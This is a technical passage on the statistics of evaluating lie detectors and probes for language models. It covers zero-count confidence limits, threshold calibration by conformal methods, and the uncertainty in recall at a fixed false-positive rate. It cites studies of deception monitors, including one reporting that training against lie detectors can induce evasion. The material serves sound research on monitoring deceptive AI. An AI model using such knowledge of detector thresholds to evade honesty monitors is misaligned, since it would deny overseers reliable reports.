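A count of zero is common in small tests, and people often misread it. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals*, a 1997 article on safety in clinical studies, points out that the usual approximate methods for calculating a confidence interval can't be applied when no adverse events occur, and that studies often leave the interval out.

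The exact answer is simpler for zero than for any other count. If the true rate is *f*, the chance that all *n* honest responses escape a flag is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce this result 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, and for small *f* the logarithm of 1 − *f* is close to −*f*, so the limit is approximately 3/*n*. This is the rule of three, which many doctors know from a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who haven't seen a disastrous complication in a procedure, provided they have more than 30 patients. For 30 patients, the rule gives 10% and the exact formula gives 9.5%.

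To claim with 95% confidence that the true false-positive rate is below 1%, a researcher needs 299 honest responses with no false alarms. To claim that it is below 0.1%, the researcher needs 2,995. Higher confidence requires more responses. Slides from NIST (2015), the US standards institute, give a "rule of 6.9" for 99.9% confidence, under which showing that a false-match rate is below 0.1% requires about 6,900 searches with no false match.

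The rule of three puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side because it gives only an upper limit on the rate. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval allows only 2.5% on that side, so its upper limit is about 3.7/*n*. That is why the table gives 3.6% rather than 3% for zero false alarms out of 100.

These limits change how some results from earlier sections should be read. Even with no false alarms on Bajwa and Poesio's 27 honest examples, the true rate could still be as high as 10.5%. Kramár and colleagues' attention probe flagged none of 812 long benign prompts, but its true rate could still be as high as 0.37%, or 3,700 false alarms per million prompts. That limit assumes the prompts are independent, but these reused existing requests, so the actual limit may be higher.

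A sample of 299 responses is the smallest that can show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%, and only if it contains no false alarms. A detector with a true rate of 0.5% produces no false alarms in 299 responses only 22% of the time. Even a detector with a true rate of 0.1% produces at least one about a quarter of the time. Researchers can plan in advance to allow one false alarm, but they then need 473 responses, or 628 to allow two. They can't instead keep adding batches of responses until the upper confidence limit drops below 1%, because each extra check gives the detector another chance to pass by luck.

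### Using the limit as if it were the rate

An upper limit is a cautious bound on the rates the data can't rule out, and it is a bad estimate of the true rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a paper on events that have not yet occurred, argues that using such limits in further calculations can backfire, and that it is better "to be candid than conservative".

The Bayesian alternative it proposes is to state beforehand how plausible each rate is, then update on the data. The starting point, called a prior, strongly affects the result when the count is zero. Suppose the detector flags none of 300 honest responses. If every rate from 0 to 100% was equally plausible beforehand, the updated average is 0.33%, and there's a 95% chance that the true rate is below 0.99%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard way to express ignorance, gives an average of 0.17% and a 95%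 limit of 0.64%. Someone planning how many reviewers to hire for a million honest responses would expect about 3,300 false alarms under the first prior and 1,700 under the second. Using the rule-of-three limit as if it were the rate would give 10,000.

The paper therefore favors priors based on real information, which is often available for a lie detector. If a threshold was meant to flag 1% of honest responses, a rate near 1% is more plausible than one near 0.01%. Suppose the researcher's prior is equivalent to 1,000 earlier honest responses with ten false alarms. After 300 more honest responses with no false alarms, the average estimated rate falls only from 1% to 10/1,300, or 0.77%. But the prior may come from data unlike the test sample, and then it pulls the estimate towards the wrong rate. It makes sense to report the count and the Clopper-Pearson interval too, so that readers who distrust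 the prior can check them.

### How many honest responses are enough

An upper limit can come from a few hundred responses, but a precise estimate takes far more. If the 95% interval should extend no further than a fraction *h* of the true rate on either side, then 1.96 standard errors must equal *hf*. Solving for *n* gives

*n* = 1.96²(1 − *f*)/(*fh*²).

When the false-positive rate *f* is small, estimating it to within a relative error of *h* at 95% confidence requires about (1.96/*h*)² expected false alarms, whatever the rate. Halving the relative error takes four times as many false alarms. Producing the same number of false alarms takes ten times as many responses at a rate of 0.1% as at 1%.

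| Aim, for a threshold fixed in advance | Honest responses at 1% | Honest responses at 0.1% | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is lower, 95% confidence | 299 | 2,995 | none |
| The same, allowing one false alarm | 473 | 4,742 | at most 1 |
| Estimate the rate to within 50%, 95% confidence | 1,500 | 15,400 | about 15 |
| Estimate it to within 30%, 90% confidence | 3,000 | 30,000 | about 30 |
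| Estimate it to within 20%, 95% confidence | 9,500 | 96,000 | about 95 |
| Estimate it to within 10%, 95% confidence | 38,000 | 384,000 | about 380 |

"Within 20%" is relative to the rate, so at a rate of 1% it means between 0.8% and 1.2%. At a rate of 0.1%, the same relative precision requires more honest responses than Liars' Bench has honest and lying responses combined.

The row with 30 false alarms corresponds to the "rule of 30", a rule of thumb from George Doddington, who worked on evaluating speaker recognition. *Biometric Testing Best Practices*, a guide to testing fingerprint readers and similar systems, states that a test must produce at least 30 errors to give 90% confidence that the true error rate is within 30% of the observed one. For example, 30 errors in 3,000 independent trials give 90% confidence that the true rate is between 0.7% and 1.3%. The number 30 comes from the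 formula above with 1.645, the value for 90% confidence, in place of 1.96. At 95% confidence, the formula requires 43 errors.

The guide warns that its rules understate the uncertainty when trials aren't independent. Ten attempts by each of 100 people carry less information than one attempt by each of 1,000 people, and the same goes for ten answers to each of 100 prompts.

The estimation rows also assume a symmetric interval, which is inaccurate when there are few false alarms. For 15 false alarms in 1,500 responses, the Clopper-Pearson interval runs from about 0.56% to 1.64%, so the true rate could be as much as 64% above the observed 1%, rather than the planned 50%. For 95 in 9,500, the interval runs from 0.81% to 1.22%, which is close to the planned margin of 20%.

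Simić ran a test of roughly that size. He set a threshold for a neural network with a target false-positive rate of 1%, then checked it on 13,100 fresh negatives and observed a rate of 1.0%. That is about 131 false alarms, which gives an interval of roughly 0.84% to 1.19% for the true rate. The network classifies probability distributions rather than lies, and he could simulate as many examples as he liked.

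Estimating a 1% false-positive rate to within 20% or 30% takes thousands of honest responses. The number needed to show that the rate is below a given limit depends on how far below it the true rate is. If a detector's true rate is exactly 1%, no number of responses can show that it is below 1%, and a threshold chosen to flag 1% of honest responses will often put a detector in that position. Showing that the rate is below 2% is more realistic. With 1,000 honest responses, 12 or fewer false alarms would support that claim at 95% confidence, and a detector with a true rate of 1% would meet that standard about 79% of the time.

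Showing that a false-positive rate is much too high takes far fewer responses than showing that it is low enough. If the true rate were 1%, five or more false alarms in 100 responses would occur in only about one test in 300, so a researcher who sees five has good reason to reject the threshold. Gao's monitor raised 14 false alarms in 75 test cases, which gives a Wilson interval of 11.5% to 28.9%. That interval is too wide to pin down the actual rate, but it excludes the 10% target.

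## How much a threshold varies when it is picked from a sample

Suppose a researcher sets the threshold at the tenth-highest of 1,000 scores from honest responses, and the detector flags any response scoring at or above it. The detector then flags ten of those 1,000 responses by design, even if the scores are random.

If a threshold is chosen to flag ten of 1,000 honest responses, another sample of 1,000 would give a different threshold with a different true false-positive rate. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018) warn in *Neyman-Pearson classification* that when a classifier must keep one kind of error below a limit, tuning the observed error rate to that limit won't keep the true rate below it with high probability. With the tenth-highest of 1,000 scores as the threshold, the true rate exceeds 1% almost half the time.

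### The distribution of the true rate

The true false-positive rate at a threshold picked from a sample follows a known distribution, which is the same for every detector. This holds if the honest scores are independent, come from one population and never tie.

The tail share of an honest response is the share of all honest responses that score higher. A response at the 97th percentile has a tail share of 3%. A randomly drawn honest response has a 3% chance of being in the top 3% and a 20% chance of being in the top 20%, so its tail share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. This holds for any continuous distribution of scores, so the result does not depend on the distribution's shape.

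Now put the threshold at the *k*-th largest of *n* scores. The true false-positive rate *f* is the tail share of the response that set the threshold, and this is the *k*-th smallest of the *n* tail shares. It is greater than some level *u* only if fewer than *k* responses have tail shares of *u* or less. Each response does so with probability *u*, so the number that do is binomial:

P(*f* > *u*) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) *u*ʲ(1 − *u*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over *j* = 0, 1, …, *k* − 1.

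Differentiating this sum gives the density of *f*. Neighbouring terms cancel, and what remains is

*n*! / ((*k* − 1)!(*n* − *k*)!) · *u*ᵏ⁻¹(1 − *u*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

which is the density of the Beta(*k*, *n* + 1 − *k*) distribution. Its mean is *k*/(*n* + 1).

The result is standard in conformal prediction, a family of methods that use a calibration sample to control how often a model's predictions are wrong. Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026) state it in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* for coverage, the share of new scores at or below the threshold. Coverage is one minus the false-positive rate, and they count ranks from the smallest score, so the two parameters swap places.

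The table gives the middle 95% of the distribution for several sample sizes.

| Honest responses | Threshold at | Target | 95% range of the true rate | Chance of exceeding the target | Chance of exceeding twice the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | highest score | 1% | 0.03% to 3.6% | 37% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 10th highest | 1% | 0.48% to 1.7% | 46% | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 100th highest | 1% | 0.81% to 1.2% | 49% | almost none |
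| 1,000 | highest score | 0.1% | 0.003% to 0.37% | 37% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 10th highest | 0.1% | 0.05% to 0.17% | 46% | 0.5% |

The relative error depends almost entirely on *k*, the rank of the score used as the threshold. The standard deviation of the true false-positive rate is about 1/√*k* times its mean, or 32% for the tenth-highest score, whether that score comes from 1,000 responses or 10,000. When the threshold is the highest score, the standard deviation is as large as the mean.

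These ranges come from the same binomial probabilities as the Clopper-Pearson interval. For the tenth-highest of 1,000 scores, the lower end (0.48%) is the Clopper-Pearson lower limit for ten false alarms, and the upper end (1.7%) is the upper limit for nine. However, picking the threshold this way fixes the number of false alarms and lets the true rate vary from sample to sample, whereas a threshold set in advance has a fixed true rate and a varying count.

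The more thresholds a study sets, the wider the range of their true false-positive rates is likely to be. Cooney and colleagues list "fragile threshold calibration" among the recurring problems that can substantially affect headline numbers. They trained a separate detector, with its own threshold, for each of the 31 models they compared. If each threshold were set for a 1% false-positive rate on its own 1,000 independent answers, the 31 true rates would typically range from about 0.5% to 1.7%, a more than threefold difference due to chance.

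### A guarantee about the average

Conformal prediction guarantees a false-positive rate only on average over possible samples, so the rate for a particular threshold can be higher. If the threshold is the tenth-highest of 1,000 honest scores, a new honest score exceeds it with probability 10/1,001, just under 1%. This follows from ranks alone, because a new score is equally likely to land in any of the 1,001 gaps around the old ones, and ten of those gaps are above the threshold.

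That probability averages over all the calibration samples the researcher might have drawn, but someone who runs a detector draws one sample and keeps its threshold. Ramos and colleagues give an example with 30 calibration scores and a target equivalent to a 10% false-positive rate. The average rate is below 10%, as guaranteed, but about 15% of samples give a rate above 15%, and about 4% give one above 20%.

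*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends a calibration sample of 1,000 as sufficient for most purposes. This is reasonable for a target false-positive rate of 10%, where the true rate would usually fall between 8.2% and 11.9%. With the same sample size, the true rate can be 70% above a 1% target and more than three times a 0.1% target.

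*Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques, 2023) tabulates the sample sizes needed for targets of 5% and above. At 5%, keeping the true rate within one percentage point of the target with 95% probability takes 1,806 calibration scores, and keeping it within half a point takes 7,278. A 1% target needs a tighter margin, because a rate one point too high would be double the target. Keeping it within 0.2 points takes about 9,500 honest responses, the same number needed to estimate a fixed threshold's rate that precisely.

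### How far the threshold itself moves

The Beta distribution describes the true rate. How far the threshold moves on the detector's own scale depends on the distribution of scores as well. Let α be the target rate, *q* the score that exactly a share α of all honest responses exceed, and *g*(*q*) the density of honest scores at *q*. In large samples, the variance of the threshold is approximately

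α(1 − α) / (*n g*(*q*)²).

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the variance of the true false-positive rate as α(1 − α)/(*n* + 2), which is where the numerator and *n* come from. The density *g*(*q*) converts errors in the rate into errors in the score, because raising the threshold by a small amount *d* lowers the rate by about *g*(*q*) · *d*. An error of *e* in the rate therefore corresponds to an error of *e*/*g*(*q*) in the score. Where honest scores are sparse, *g*(*q*) is small, and the threshold can move a long way before it passes another score.

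For standard normal scores and 1,000 honest responses, the standard error of the median is 0.04 standard deviations. At the 1% threshold, 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, the density drops from 0.40 at the median to 0.027, and the standard error is 0.12. At the 0.1% threshold, 3.09 standard deviations above the mean, the density is 0.0034 and the standard error is 0.30.

The threshold varies more when scores have heavier tails. If scores followed an exponential distribution, also with a standard deviation of 1, the threshold's standard error would be 0.31 at a 1% false-positive rate and 1.0 at 0.1%. The true false-positive rate would vary exactly as much as before.

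The approximation treats the threshold's error as normal and symmetric, which works only if a fair number of scores lie above the threshold. If the threshold is the tenth-highest of 1,000 normally distributed scores, the approximate 95% range is 2.09 to 2.56 and the exact range is 2.12 to 2.59. If it is the highest of the 1,000, the approximate range is 2.51 to 3.67, but the exact range is 2.68 to 4.05. The approximation therefore understates how high one unusually high score can push the threshold.

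It also fails if there is a gap in the scores near *q*. Suppose 1% of honest responses are very short replies that score around 5, and the rest are standard normal. In 54% of samples of 1,000, there are at least ten short replies, so the tenth-highest score is near 5. In the other 46%, the tenth-highest score belongs to an ordinary response and is usually around 3. The threshold therefore jumps between two values from sample to sample, and no standard error describes that well. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under High-Dimensional Settings* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2015) rules out such gaps by requiring that some minimum share of the negatives score just above the ideal threshold. It shows that without this condition, a classifier can keep missing more positives than it needs to.

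### Tied scores

When a judge grades responses from 0 to 10, almost all of the scores are tied. Suppose it grades 1,000 honest responses and gives four of them a 10 and twelve a 9. The tenth-highest grade is 9. A detector that flags grades above 9 flags four responses (0.4%), and one that flags grades of 9 or more flags 16 (1.6%), so no cutoff gives 1%. With continuous scores, the choice between "above" and "at or above" only affects whether the detector flags the one calibration response that set the threshold, and the true false-positive rate is the same.

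Flagging only scores strictly above the threshold is safer than also flagging scores equal to it. Tong and colleagues use the strict rule, and with ties its true false-positive rate is no more likely to exceed any given level than the Beta distribution implies. Zhao and colleagues state the same bound for the rule that also flags scores equal to the threshold. The two rules are equivalent for continuous scores, but with ties the bound can fail for the second rule. If every honest response got a grade of 0, the threshold would be 0 and the second rule would flag all of them.

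Marques points out that a random tie-breaker can always remove ties. In the example, the detector could flag every response scored 10 and a random half of those scored 9, for an average of ten flags. But it might then flag a response on one run and pass it on the next, which is awkward to explain to a reviewer.

Cooney and colleagues fixed their judge's cutoff in advance, so it doesn't vary with the sample, but its false-positive rate could be anything. Every honest response the judge grades can be used to estimate that rate, and the binomial intervals apply directly.

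Probe scores can tie too. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, neighbouring values between 2 and 4 are 1/64 apart, so some different scores become equal when stored in this format.

### What a quantile function returns

Any threshold between the tenth- and eleventh-highest of 1,000 scores has ten scores above it, so software that computes "the 99th percentile" has to pick a point in that range. One common default sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the score at position 1 + (1 − α)(*n* − 1), interpolating if the position isn't a whole number. For 1,000 scores and a 1% target, the position is 990.01, just above the eleventh-highest score. The conformal rule takes the score at position (1 − α)(*n* + 1), rounded up, which is the tenth-highest. The choice of rule makes little difference to a median but a large difference when only one or two scores lie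 above the threshold.

| Sample and target | Common default | Average true rate | Conformal rule | Average true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 scores, 1% | just above the 11th highest | 1.1% | 10th highest | 1.0% |
| 100 scores, 1% | just above the 2nd highest | 2.0% | highest | 1.0% |
| 1,000 scores, 0.1% | just above the 2nd highest | 0.2% | highest | 0.1% |
| 100 scores, 0.1% | a little below the highest | just over 1% | infinity | 0% |

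With 100 scores and a 1% target, the common default method of choosing a threshold gives a true false-positive rate that averages twice the target. The same happens with 1,000 scores and a 0.1% target. In both cases, the false-positive rate in the calibration sample exactly matches the target, so checking it doesn't reveal the error.

The last row is more dangerous, because 100 scores are too few for a 0.1% threshold. Marques gives the minimum sample for the conformal rule as (1 − α)/α, which is 99 honest responses for a 1% target and 999 for 0.1%. Below that minimum, the rule sets the threshold at infinity, so the detector flags nothing and the failure is obvious. With 100 scores, the common default instead returns an ordinary-looking threshold with about ten times the intended false-positive rate.

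*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) reports a case in which there were too few honest examples to set a stricter threshold. The researchers set their detector's threshold on about 300 validation examples, a tenth of the data they had for training it. A threshold that flagged none of the honest examples already caught 50% to 60% of the lies, so they couldn't choose an operating point with lower recall. On the much larger full dataset, a recall of 50% corresponded to a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. They estimated that distinguishing stricter thresholds would take on the order of thousands of examples. Even if all 300 examples had been honest, the true false-positive rate with the threshold at the highest score could have been anywhere from 0.008% to 1.2%.

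### Checking the threshold on other responses

The Beta distribution describes how the true false-positive rate varies over many calibration samples, but not whether a particular sample gave a high or low one. A separate test sample can help determine that, because the binomial intervals for a fixed threshold apply to it. The test can also reveal problems that the Beta calculation assumes are absent, such as ties or a threshold computed from tokens instead of responses.

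The number of false alarms in a new test depends on chance both in the test sample and in the sample used to set the threshold. Suppose a threshold set at the tenth-highest of 1,000 scores produces 18 false alarms in another 1,000 honest responses. If the true rate were exactly 1%, a count that high would occur only 1.4% of the time, but the true rate at this threshold is probably somewhat different. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) accounts for this by treating the count as binomial for any one threshold and letting the underlying rate vary between thresholds according to a Beta distribution. The resulting Beta-binomial distribution gives 18 or more false alarms about 6% of the time. The result is still evidence that this threshold flags too many honest responses, but it is weak evidence that the two samples came from different populations.

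A test sample can be used only once to check a threshold. If a researcher sees 18 false alarms, raises the threshold until 10 remain and reports a 1% false-positive rate, the test sample has become a second calibration sample, and the new threshold has to be tested on new responses.

Swapping the two samples doesn't avoid this. Suppose 2,000 responses are split into halves of 1,000, and a threshold is set at the tenth-highest score in each half and tested on the other. The higher threshold always gives nine or fewer false alarms, because the half it is tested on has only nine scores above its own, lower threshold. The lower threshold always gives ten or more, because the ten highest scores in the other half all exceed it. The average of the two false-alarm rates tends to be close to 1%, almost as automatically as the rate in a calibration sample.

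### Dividing a fixed supply

Using more responses to test the threshold leaves fewer for choosing it. The next table shows three ways to divide 2,000 honest responses when the target false-positive rate is 1%. The last column gives the Clopper-Pearson interval if the detector flags 1% of the test sample.

| Calibration sample | Test sample | 95% range of the true rate before testing | Interval after testing |
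|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,500 | 0.33% to 2.0% | 0.56% to 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.48% to 1.7% | 0.48% to 1.8% |
| 1,500 | 500 | 0.56% to 1.6% | 0.33% to 2.3% |

A larger calibration sample brings the true false-positive rate closer to the target, and a larger test sample measures that rate more precisely. The gap between the target and the observed test rate has a variance of roughly α(1 − α)(1/*n* + 1/*m*) for *n* calibration and *m* test responses, so an equal split minimises the expected gap. This is a sensible default, but the best split depends on what the detector is for. In a published comparison, readers need to know the actual false-positive rate, and a threshold at 1.4% does little harm if the paper reports it accurately, so the test sample should get more of the responses. If reviewers will read every flagged response, they will soon find out how many are false alarms, so it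 makes more sense to use most of the responses for calibration.

Another option is to test the procedure on separate halves and then set the final threshold from all 2,000 responses. This narrows the 95% range of the true false-positive rate to between 0.61% and 1.5%, but it leaves the final threshold untested, so the claimed accuracy relies on the Beta distribution and its assumptions. With a 0.1% target, no division of 2,000 responses works well. If they were split equally, the highest of 1,000 scores would set the threshold, and the other 1,000 responses would produce an average of one false alarm to check it.

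Training the probe is a third use for honest responses. Training pushes the scores of honest examples down, so a threshold set on those same examples will usually be too low and flag too many new honest responses. Zhao and colleagues reserve half of their negatives for setting the threshold and use the rest to build the classifier. Tong and colleagues try training shares from 10% to 90% and keep the one that misses the fewest positives in cross-validation. The number of responses used for training affects how well the probe separates lies from honest responses, but it doesn't change the Beta distribution, which depends only on the calibration sample.

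Randomly splitting one pool of honest responses, in any proportions, tests the threshold only on the kind of responses in that pool. If all 2,000 are Alpaca answers, the test measures the false-positive rate on Alpaca answers. When honest responses from the detector's intended use are scarce, they are more useful in the test sample than in the sample used to pick the threshold, because testing on them can show that a threshold works on Alpaca answers but not in the intended use.

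## How an uncertain threshold changes the measured share of lies caught

A threshold that is set too low flags too many honest responses, but it also catches more lies. A result such as "75% recall at a 1% false-positive rate" therefore has sampling error from both the honest responses used to set the threshold and the lies used to measure recall. If a detector catches 150 of 200 lies, a binomial interval on that result covers only the error from the sample of lies, and the error from the threshold is often larger. Recall can be very sensitive to the threshold. For example, it fell from 96% to 73.2% when Cooney and colleagues corrected a calibration error.

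Medical researchers have the same problem when they set a diagnostic test's cutoff so that, for example, 90% of healthy patients test negative. They call recall "sensitivity" and one minus the false-positive rate "specificity". Zhou and Qin (2003), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Sensitivity at a Fixed Level of Specificity*, point out that the simple binomial interval treats an estimated cutoff as if it were known. One of their examples is a test that predicts which patients will recover badly from a severe head injury. The 19 patients who recovered well set the cutoff, and the test caught 26 of the 41 who recovered badly (63.4%). The binomial interval for that share is 49% to 78%, while Zhou and Qin's preferred interval, which allows for the uncertain cutoff, is 43% to 84%.

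Whether the interval should include the threshold's error depends on the claim. For the share of lies caught at a fixed threshold of 2.4, the binomial interval on the lies is correct. The false-positive rate at 2.4 then needs its own interval, from a test sample of honest responses. *Inference for ROC Curves Based on Estimated Predictive Indices* (2021) notes that the two observed rates are independent at a fixed threshold, so two 97.5% intervals will both contain the true rates about 95% of the time. "Recall at a 1% false-positive rate" refers instead to a threshold that nobody knows exactly, so its interval should include the threshold's error.

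### Adding the two variances

Suppose a researcher sets a threshold *T* using *n* honest responses and tests it on *m* lies. Let *R*(*t*) be the share of all lies that score above *t*. For a given *T*, the number of lies caught is binomial, so the observed recall (the share of the *m* lies caught) has variance *R*(*T*)(1 − *R*(*T*))/*m*. But *T* would differ with another sample of *n* honest responses, and so would *R*(*T*). The total variance of the observed recall is therefore the average of *R*(*T*)(1 − *R*(*T*))/*m* over such samples, plus the variance of *R*(*T*) across them.

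The ROC curve gives the second part. If its slope at the target rate α is *s*, an error of *e* in the true false-positive rate changes recall by about *s* · *e*. The true rate at a threshold picked from *n* honest scores has a variance of about α(1 − α)/*n*, so

variance of observed recall ≈ *R*(1 − *R*)/*m* + *s*²α(1 − α)/*n*,

where *R* is the recall at the ideal threshold. The slope *s* equals the density of the lies' scores at that threshold divided by the density of the honest scores there. It is steep when many lies and few honest responses score close to the threshold.

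Zhou and Qin give the same formula, building on a 1987 proposal by Linnet. They also explain why the usual corrections to the binomial interval don't help. Every lie's score is compared with the same estimated threshold, so the results for different lies are no longer independent. If the threshold is too high, the error affects every lie, and testing more lies won't average it out.

### An example with normal scores

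Suppose honest scores have a standard normal distribution and lies have the same distribution shifted up by 3. A threshold of 2.33 gives a 1% false-positive rate, and 75% of lies score above it. At that threshold, the density of lies is 0.318 and the density of honest responses is 0.0267, a ratio of about 12. Near a 1% false-positive rate, a small change in that rate therefore changes recall by about 12 times as much.

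At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the threshold is 3.09 and recall is 46%. The slope is now 118, so an error of 0.1 percentage points in the false-positive rate changes recall by about 12 percentage points. The table gives the standard errors of recall, in percentage points, for 200 lies. The last column shows how often a nominal 95% binomial interval computed from the lies alone would contain the true recall, assuming the errors are normally distributed.

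| Target rate | Honest responses | Error from the lies | Error from the threshold | Combined | Coverage of the lies-only interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 3.1 | 11.9 | 12.3 | 38% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 78% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 3.1 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 93% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 3.5 | 11.8 | 12.3 | 43% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 82% |

With 1,000 honest responses and a 1% false-positive target, the measured share of lies caught would have a standard error of 3.8 points even if the test included a million lies. With 10,000 honest responses, the sample of lies becomes the main source of error.

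The formula treats the ROC curve as a straight line, which is a poor approximation when the threshold is very uncertain. In this example, doubling the false-positive rate from 1% to 2% gains 8 points of recall, while halving it to 0.5% loses 9, so large errors are lopsided. If the threshold is the highest of 100 honest scores, the central 95% range for true recall is 32% to 89%. If it is the highest of 1,000, with a target false-positive rate of 0.1%, the range is 15% to 63%. A detector that would catch 46% of lies at the ideal threshold could easily catch only a quarter, just because one honest response scored unusually high.

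Real ROC curves can be steeper. For the *AgentDecept* probe that tripled its recall between false-positive rates of 1% and 2%, the average slope over that range was roughly 38. The Wilson interval for its recall at 1% (7 of 37) runs from about 9% to 34%, well below its 57% recall at 2%.

The formula also helps with planning. Janes and Pepe, in *The optimal ratio of cases to controls for estimating the classification accuracy*, point out that the common practice of sampling equal numbers of both groups may not suit a study of classification, and derive the best ratio. For a fixed total number of responses, the variance above is smallest when

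*n*/*m* = *s*√(α(1 − α)) / √(*R*(1 − *R*)).

In the example, that ratio is 2.7 honest responses per lie at a 1% false-positive rate and 7.5 at 0.1%. Honest responses are also much easier to collect than lies, so the sensible ratio is even higher. A test set with equal numbers of both works well enough for balanced accuracy but is a poor design for measuring recall at a strict threshold.

### Resampling both groups

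To use the formula on real data, a researcher has to estimate the slope, and that requires the density of honest scores in a region that may contain only ten of them. Zhou and Qin warn that poor density estimates can badly affect the resulting interval. Platt, Hanley and Yang (2000), in *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals for the Sensitivity of a Quantitative Diagnostic Test*, used the bootstrap, which avoids the slope altogether. It treats the sample as if it were the whole population and draws new samples from it. For a lie detector, the simplest version has four steps:

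1. Draw *n* scores at random from the *n* honest scores, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Set a new threshold from this resample, using the same rule as before.
3. Draw *m* lies from the *m* lies in the same way, and record the share that score above the new threshold.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times or so, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the recorded shares.

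The second step is essential. If the threshold stays where it was, the resampling reproduces only the binomial error of the lies.

Statisticians have proposed several refinements of the last step. Platt and colleagues used a version called BCa, which corrects for bias and skew, and found it at least as accurate as older methods in many standard situations. Zhou and Qin then found cases where it did badly. In simulations with 20 patients in each group and a true sensitivity of 93% at 80% specificity, the 95% BCa interval contained the true value only 71% of the time, compared with 93% for their own interval. To calculate theirs, they added two caught cases and two missed ones to every resample, then took the range within 1.96 bootstrap standard deviations of the bootstrap average.

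They also tried both methods on a test for melanoma, with 21 patients who had the disease and 51 who didn't. At 90% specificity the observed sensitivity was 71%, but the BCa interval ran from 100% to 100%. Zhou and Qin's interval ran from 28.5% to 93.4%, which is so wide that it is nearly useless, but it does reflect how little 72 patients can show. *A better confidence interval for the sensitivity at a fixed level* (2017) describes Zhou and Qin's method as the one previously recommended as best, and proposes two more.

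These results don't show what to do at a 1% false-positive rate. Zhou and Qin simulated specificities of 80% and 90% with 20 to 50 patients in a group, so two to ten healthy patients typically scored above the cutoff. At a 1% false-positive rate, a lie detector needs 200 to 1,000 honest responses to have that many above its threshold. Zhou and Qin also found their own interval unsatisfactory when samples were small and the true sensitivity was 95% or more.

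### Where the bootstrap breaks down

If the threshold is the highest of 100 honest scores, a bootstrap resample of 100 includes that score, and so gives the same threshold, with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Another 23% of resamples give the second-highest score. The bootstrap distribution of the threshold is therefore a few spikes instead of a smooth curve, however many resamples are drawn.

A more serious problem is that no resample can contain a score higher than the highest one in the original sample. A fresh set of 100 honest responses would have a higher maximum about half the time, so the bootstrap leaves out the half of outcomes in which the threshold is higher and recall is lower. In the normal example, about 5% of samples have a highest score below 1.9. At a threshold of 1.9, the detector catches 86% of lies but flags 2.9% of honest responses. If the highest score in the sample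 is 1.9, every resampled threshold is 1.9 or lower, so with 200 lies the bootstrap interval for recall would start at about 82%, which is above the 75% recall at a true 1% false-positive rate.

This weakness shrinks as more honest responses score above the threshold. When the threshold is the tenth-highest of 1,000 honest scores, the resampled thresholds mostly range from about the fifth-highest to the seventeenth-highest original score, and the sample maximum has little effect on them. Setting a 0.1% threshold at the tenth-highest score takes 10,000 honest responses.

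Order statistics give a more cautious interval that doesn't depend on resampling. The number of honest scores above the true 1% threshold is binomial. With 1,000 honest responses, that number is between 4 and 17 about 97.6% of the time, so the true threshold is very likely between the 18th-highest score and the 4th-highest. The researcher can count the lies above each of those two scores and apply binomial limits to both counts. In the normal example with 200 lies, this gives an interval of roughly 56% to 88%, compared with 65% to 84% from the variance formula. The interval is wider because this method makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution.

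With 100 honest responses, the same method gives no useful lower limit. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 scores above the true threshold. If none does, the threshold could be any distance above the highest score, and recall could be close to zero. Getting a lower limit above zero with 97.5% confidence in the threshold requires 368 honest responses for a 1% false-positive rate and 3,688 for 0.1%. A researcher with fewer responses can still report an interval, but its lower end depends on an assumption about scores that the sample doesn't contain.

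### Two detectors on the same responses

Researchers comparing two detectors usually run both on the same responses. This makes the comparison more precise than the detectors' separate intervals suggest, because a lie that is hard for one detector tends to be hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels out in the difference between their results.

Suppose that detector A catches 150 of 200 lies and detector B catches 140. Both catch 130 of them, A alone catches 20, and B alone catches 10. Only the 30 lies on which they disagree affect the difference of 5 points. If *b* and *c* are the numbers of lies that only A and only B catch, the standard error of the difference is

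√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*m*) / *m*,

which is 2.7 points here. Treating the two results as if they came from different lies would give 4.5 points. *Compbdt*, which describes software for comparing diagnostic tests on the same patients, names McNemar's test as a traditional way to check such a difference. It asks whether a 20-to-10 split is more uneven than coin flips would produce. An exact version gives a p-value of about 0.10.

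McNemar's test treats the thresholds as fixed, so it tests only whether A at its threshold catches more lies than B at its own. A comparison of recall at a 1% false-positive rate must also include the error in each threshold. Suppose that 1,000 honest responses set both thresholds, and that both detectors have a slope of 12. If different honest responses score highest on each detector, the two threshold errors are unrelated and together contribute a standard error of about 5.3 points to the difference in recall. The combined standard error is then about 6 points, so a 5-point lead for A is weak evidence that A is better. If the same responses score highest on both detectors, much of the threshold error cancels. Telling which case applies requires looking at the scores.

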